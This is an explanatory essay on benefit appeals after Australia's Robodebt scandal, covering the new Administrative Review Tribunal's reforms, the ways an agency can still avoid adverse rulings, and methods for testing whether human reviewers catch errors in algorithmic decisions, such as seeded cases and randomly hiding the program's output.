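Evidence on whether help changes the results of appeals is mixed. Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics* reports that 58.2% of benefit appeals with an oral hearing succeeded in Northern Ireland in the year to March 2026, and that people had a better chance with an oral hearing than without one. However, people who ask for a hearing may also have stronger cases. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) avoided that problem with a randomised trial, in which Harvard law students offered to represent people in unemployment benefit appeals in Massachusetts.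 The trial found that the offer had no clear effect on who won and delayed the cases. Many people without the offer found a representative elsewhere, which would have reduced any difference.

Representation probably matters more when the dispute is about the system's method. Few claimants would think to argue that averaging breaches the Social Security Act, and Chaplin had free lawyers to argue about three words in the Act.

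### Five Australian reforms and the events of March 2017

The Administrative Review Tribunal opened on 14 October 2024. Seven months earlier, its future president, Kyrou, had described five changes he expected to prevent another Robodebt. Carney's first ruling, in March 2017, is a good test of them.

Carney had no power to make the department attend his hearing. Under the new law he could have ordered an official to come and explain which provision allowed averaging.

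Carney's ruling would probably have become public as well. The new tribunal must publish a decision if its president considers that it involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy. Other members could then have read his reasoning before deciding similar cases, and claimants could have quoted it.

The tribunal's leaders must now look for systemic issues in its cases. The deputy president responsible for social security would have reported the problem to the president, whose job includes informing ministers and agencies.

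The president could also have sent the next averaging case to the new Guidance and Appeals Panel. The panel has two or three members for such a case, including the president or a deputy, and the agency must take part. Other members must normally consider its decision in similar cases but do not have to follow it. A panel decision would have made it much harder for the members who accepted averaging to overlook the legal question.

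The fifth reform revived the Administrative Review Council, which monitors how the government makes and reviews decisions. The Council could have investigated averaging and sent parliament a public report, but it had no funding in 2017. The government had withdrawn its funding in the 2015–16 budget without repealing the law that created it, and a future government could defund it the same way.

Kyrou thinks the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt no later than March 2017. That is plausible, but somebody would have had to notice one decision among thousands. The panel also has a short record. By June 2025 the president had referred 18 matters to it, and its only substantive decision concerned online safety.

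Parliament changed the bill after Kyrou's speech. Neither side in a social security case can apply to the panel, so only the president can refer a case to it. The department does not attend first hearings unless the tribunal orders it to or it asks to take part. Legal advocacy groups wanted this because many claimants find a hearing easier without the department in the room.

An absent agency's duty to help the tribunal is now also narrower, covering only the steps that the Act or the tribunal requires. The new wording could make it easier for an agency to defend the kind of silence the department kept about Carney's ruling.

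### Ways an agency could still avoid a ruling

An agency that expects to lose can settle. Kyrou accepts that the department could have offered good terms to any applicant whose case reached the panel, which would probably have ended the case without a ruling on averaging. Settlement was already common at the old tribunal's second tier, where 30% of cases in 2023–24 ended in a settlement and dismissal, and the parties agreed to change the decision in another 20%. Carney has warned that the department could use dispute resolution to keep adverse rulings from becoming public. The new president could still alert ministers and the Council, but there would be no panel decision to cite.

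An agency can also keep applying its own view of the law. Chaplin's case tested the response to this within two months of the new tribunal's opening. In August 2024, a three-member bench of the old tribunal, led by Kyrou, had rejected both sides' readings of the income test, and Chaplin appealed. The department paused most similar cases but said it would decide urgent ones using its own reading if the people affected asked.

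In *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024*, Kyrou (2024) told ministers and the Council about this and proposed an inquiry. He stressed that the department had acted in good faith. The notice also quotes the department acknowledging that the pause stopped some people from reaching the tribunal, since they needed an internal review first.

The Council decided against an inquiry in March 2025. It chose to write guidance instead, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 19 May 2025* (2025). It planned to publish by 27 February 2026, but its *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026) came out on 23 June, 18 months after Kyrou's notice and six days after the High Court settled the dispute.

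Under the statement, an agency that disagrees with a ruling on the law can appeal, ask for a stay or pause the other cases affected. If it does none of these, the Council expects it to apply the ruling to everyone. The Council presents compliance as a legal duty, but Rudge and O'Donovan point out that a tribunal's reading of a statute does not bind the government as a court's does. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Nonacquiescence* describes a similar problem in the United States, where agencies decline to follow an appeals court even in cases that the same court will review.

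The outcome of Chaplin's case is a reason not to require agencies to follow tribunal rulings immediately. The department's secretary, Michael Lye, announced that the High Court had accepted the department's preferred reading of the law. If the department had adopted the tribunal's reading in 2024, it would have applied the wrong law to other people. Agencies therefore need a lawful way to disagree with a tribunal, though the Robodebt department used none of the several it had.

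A government can also ask parliament to change the law retrospectively, which no appeals body can prevent, however independent it is. After the High Court agreed to hear Chaplin's appeal, parliament validated both the method the department was defending and income apportionment, an older method the department had admitted was unlawful. Apportionment had affected up to 1.7 million people and debts of about $2.9 billion. Those affected can apply for payments of up to $600 for each debt, but anyone who accepts a payment must give up other claims against the government.

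The Council is also examining the wider system for social security appeals, including internal review, the department's absence from first hearings, access to the panel and whether the tribunal should keep two tiers. Supporters of the second tier value the informal first hearing and another chance to correct mistakes. A 2019 review by the former High Court judge Ian Callinan argued that a second tier may make officials and first-tier members less careful.

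The Administrative Review Council received 15 submissions and was due to report to the attorney-general by 30 June 2026. Its *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026) shows that the Council was still working out how to finalise the report a month later.

### A fair hearing and a correct result

In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) ran a choice experiment on reviews of algorithmic decisions. Participants repeatedly chose between hypothetical review processes that varied in who conducted the review, how they did it and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick result. They also rated human review with participation as the fairest.

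These preferences are a good reason to offer hearings, which can also produce evidence that no database contains. But the preferences do not show that human reviewers make fewer mistakes. Participants said they thought a process fair partly because it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome, which may not be the correct one.

Appellants are also badly placed to judge accuracy, because each sees only one result, and those who lose cannot tell whether a better reviewer would have decided differently. Suppose one official listens sympathetically for an hour and then upholds 40% of wrong decisions, while another works only from papers and upholds 10%. Appellants may well rate the first official higher. An agency can survey appellants to learn whether they felt heard, but it needs another test to find out whether its reviewers catch errors.

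### Seeded cases

A seeded case has a known right answer and is placed among real cases to test the reviewer. If reviewers receive 100 seeded wrong decisions and uphold 40, the miss rate is 40%. With 100 cases, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%.

A test of this size can estimate an office's miss rate but is too small to estimate a single reviewer's. A reviewer who upholds four out of ten seeded wrong decisions could easily have a true miss rate of 20% or 65%. The office's margin of error will also be wider than 10 points if a few reviewers handle most of the seeded cases and their miss rates differ greatly.

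The test should also include correct decisions, because a reviewer who cancels 60% of decisions without reading them will miss about 40% of the wrong ones. If an office with that miss rate cancels only 10 of 100 seeded correct decisions, its reviewers are distinguishing good appeals from bad ones.

Even independent reviewers miss some errors, and a miss rate does not show why. To find the cause, an agency could prepare several versions of each seeded file and randomly assign them to different reviewers. The results below are invented.

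| Version of the file | Wrong decisions upheld, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| As reviewers normally see it | 40 |
| Program's output hidden | 32 |
| Missing records added | 18 |
| Written permission to reject the program's method | 35 |

The margin of error for the difference between any two rows is about 13 points. Adding the records made a 22-point difference, which exceeds that margin, so this agency should start by improving its files. Hiding the output may also have helped, but confirming an 8-point effect would take about 400 cases of each version.

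Someone outside the agency has to decide the right answers on a test of reviewers. If the department that ran Robodebt had written such a test in 2017, it might have counted a debt based on income averaging as correct and failed an officer who cancelled it.

### Hiding the output at random

Seeded cases are artificial, and reviewers may recognise them. An agency can also test reviewers on real appeals by having a computer choose at random which reviewers see the system's output. Suppose the agency hides the output in 400 of 800 appeals. Reviewers overturn 152 decisions (38%) when the output is hidden and 120 (30%) when they can see it. The gap is 8 points, with a margin of error of 6.5 points, so seeing the output probably lowers the overturn rate by between 1.5 and 14.5 points.

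Random assignment addresses the selection problem that makes ordinary overturn rates hard to interpret, because both groups should contain about the same share of wrong decisions. But the gap shows only that the output influences reviewers, not that it misleads them. Suppose 200 decisions in each group were wrong. If the 32 extra reversals all corrected wrong decisions, showing the output raised the miss rate by 16 points. If they all overturned correct decisions, showing the output prevented 32 mistakes. Independent experts would need to re-decide a sample from both groups to tell which happened.

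Reviewers may not be independent even if those who see the algorithm's output and those who don't reach the same decisions. Both groups read the same incomplete files and follow the same guidance, so the test cannot detect dependence on those files or deference that the guidance requires. It may also understate how much the output sways reviewers, since those who aren't shown it can often guess it from the appellant's letter.

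### The ethics of testing reviewers and appeals

Airport security offers a precedent for seeded cases. Software called threat image projection adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags, then notifies the screener afterwards that the image was a test. Screeners know that this happens but not when, and the feedback also trains them.

An appeals office could follow the same rule by telling staff in advance that some files are tests. That avoids most of the deception, but it may make reviewers more careful than usual, so the test would underestimate their usual miss rate. Using the results to discipline individuals would be unfair because each reviewer gets so few test cases, and it would encourage staff to look for fakes.

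Seeded test cases are harder to use in appeals than in luggage screening. Whether an image shows a gun has a clear right answer, but reasonable reviewers can disagree about whether two people live together as a couple. Test files would therefore have to use clearer disputes, which are probably easier than many real ones. Appeals also take hours to review instead of seconds. If each takes three hours, 200 seeded cases take 600 hours that reviewers could have spent on real appeals. A tribunal would also have to hear evidence from an invented person, so re-deciding a sample of its closed cases is a better test there.

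A trial that hides the algorithm's output from reviewers affects real people's appeals. Governments have already run comparable trials, in which researchers randomised whether child protection staff and American judges saw risk scores. But an appeal reviewer may have a legal duty to consider all the relevant evidence, which might include some of the output.

In a safer design, every reviewer would record a provisional finding. Half would see the algorithm's output before recording it, and the other half would see the output after recording it but before making a final decision. The agency could then compare the two groups' provisional findings, and no reviewer would have to decide an appeal with relevant evidence hidden.

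The agency should also decide before the trial what it will do about people who lose their appeals. In the example above, reviewers who saw the output upheld 280 decisions. If the experts find that the output led reviewers to uphold wrong decisions, the agency should reopen all 280 files.
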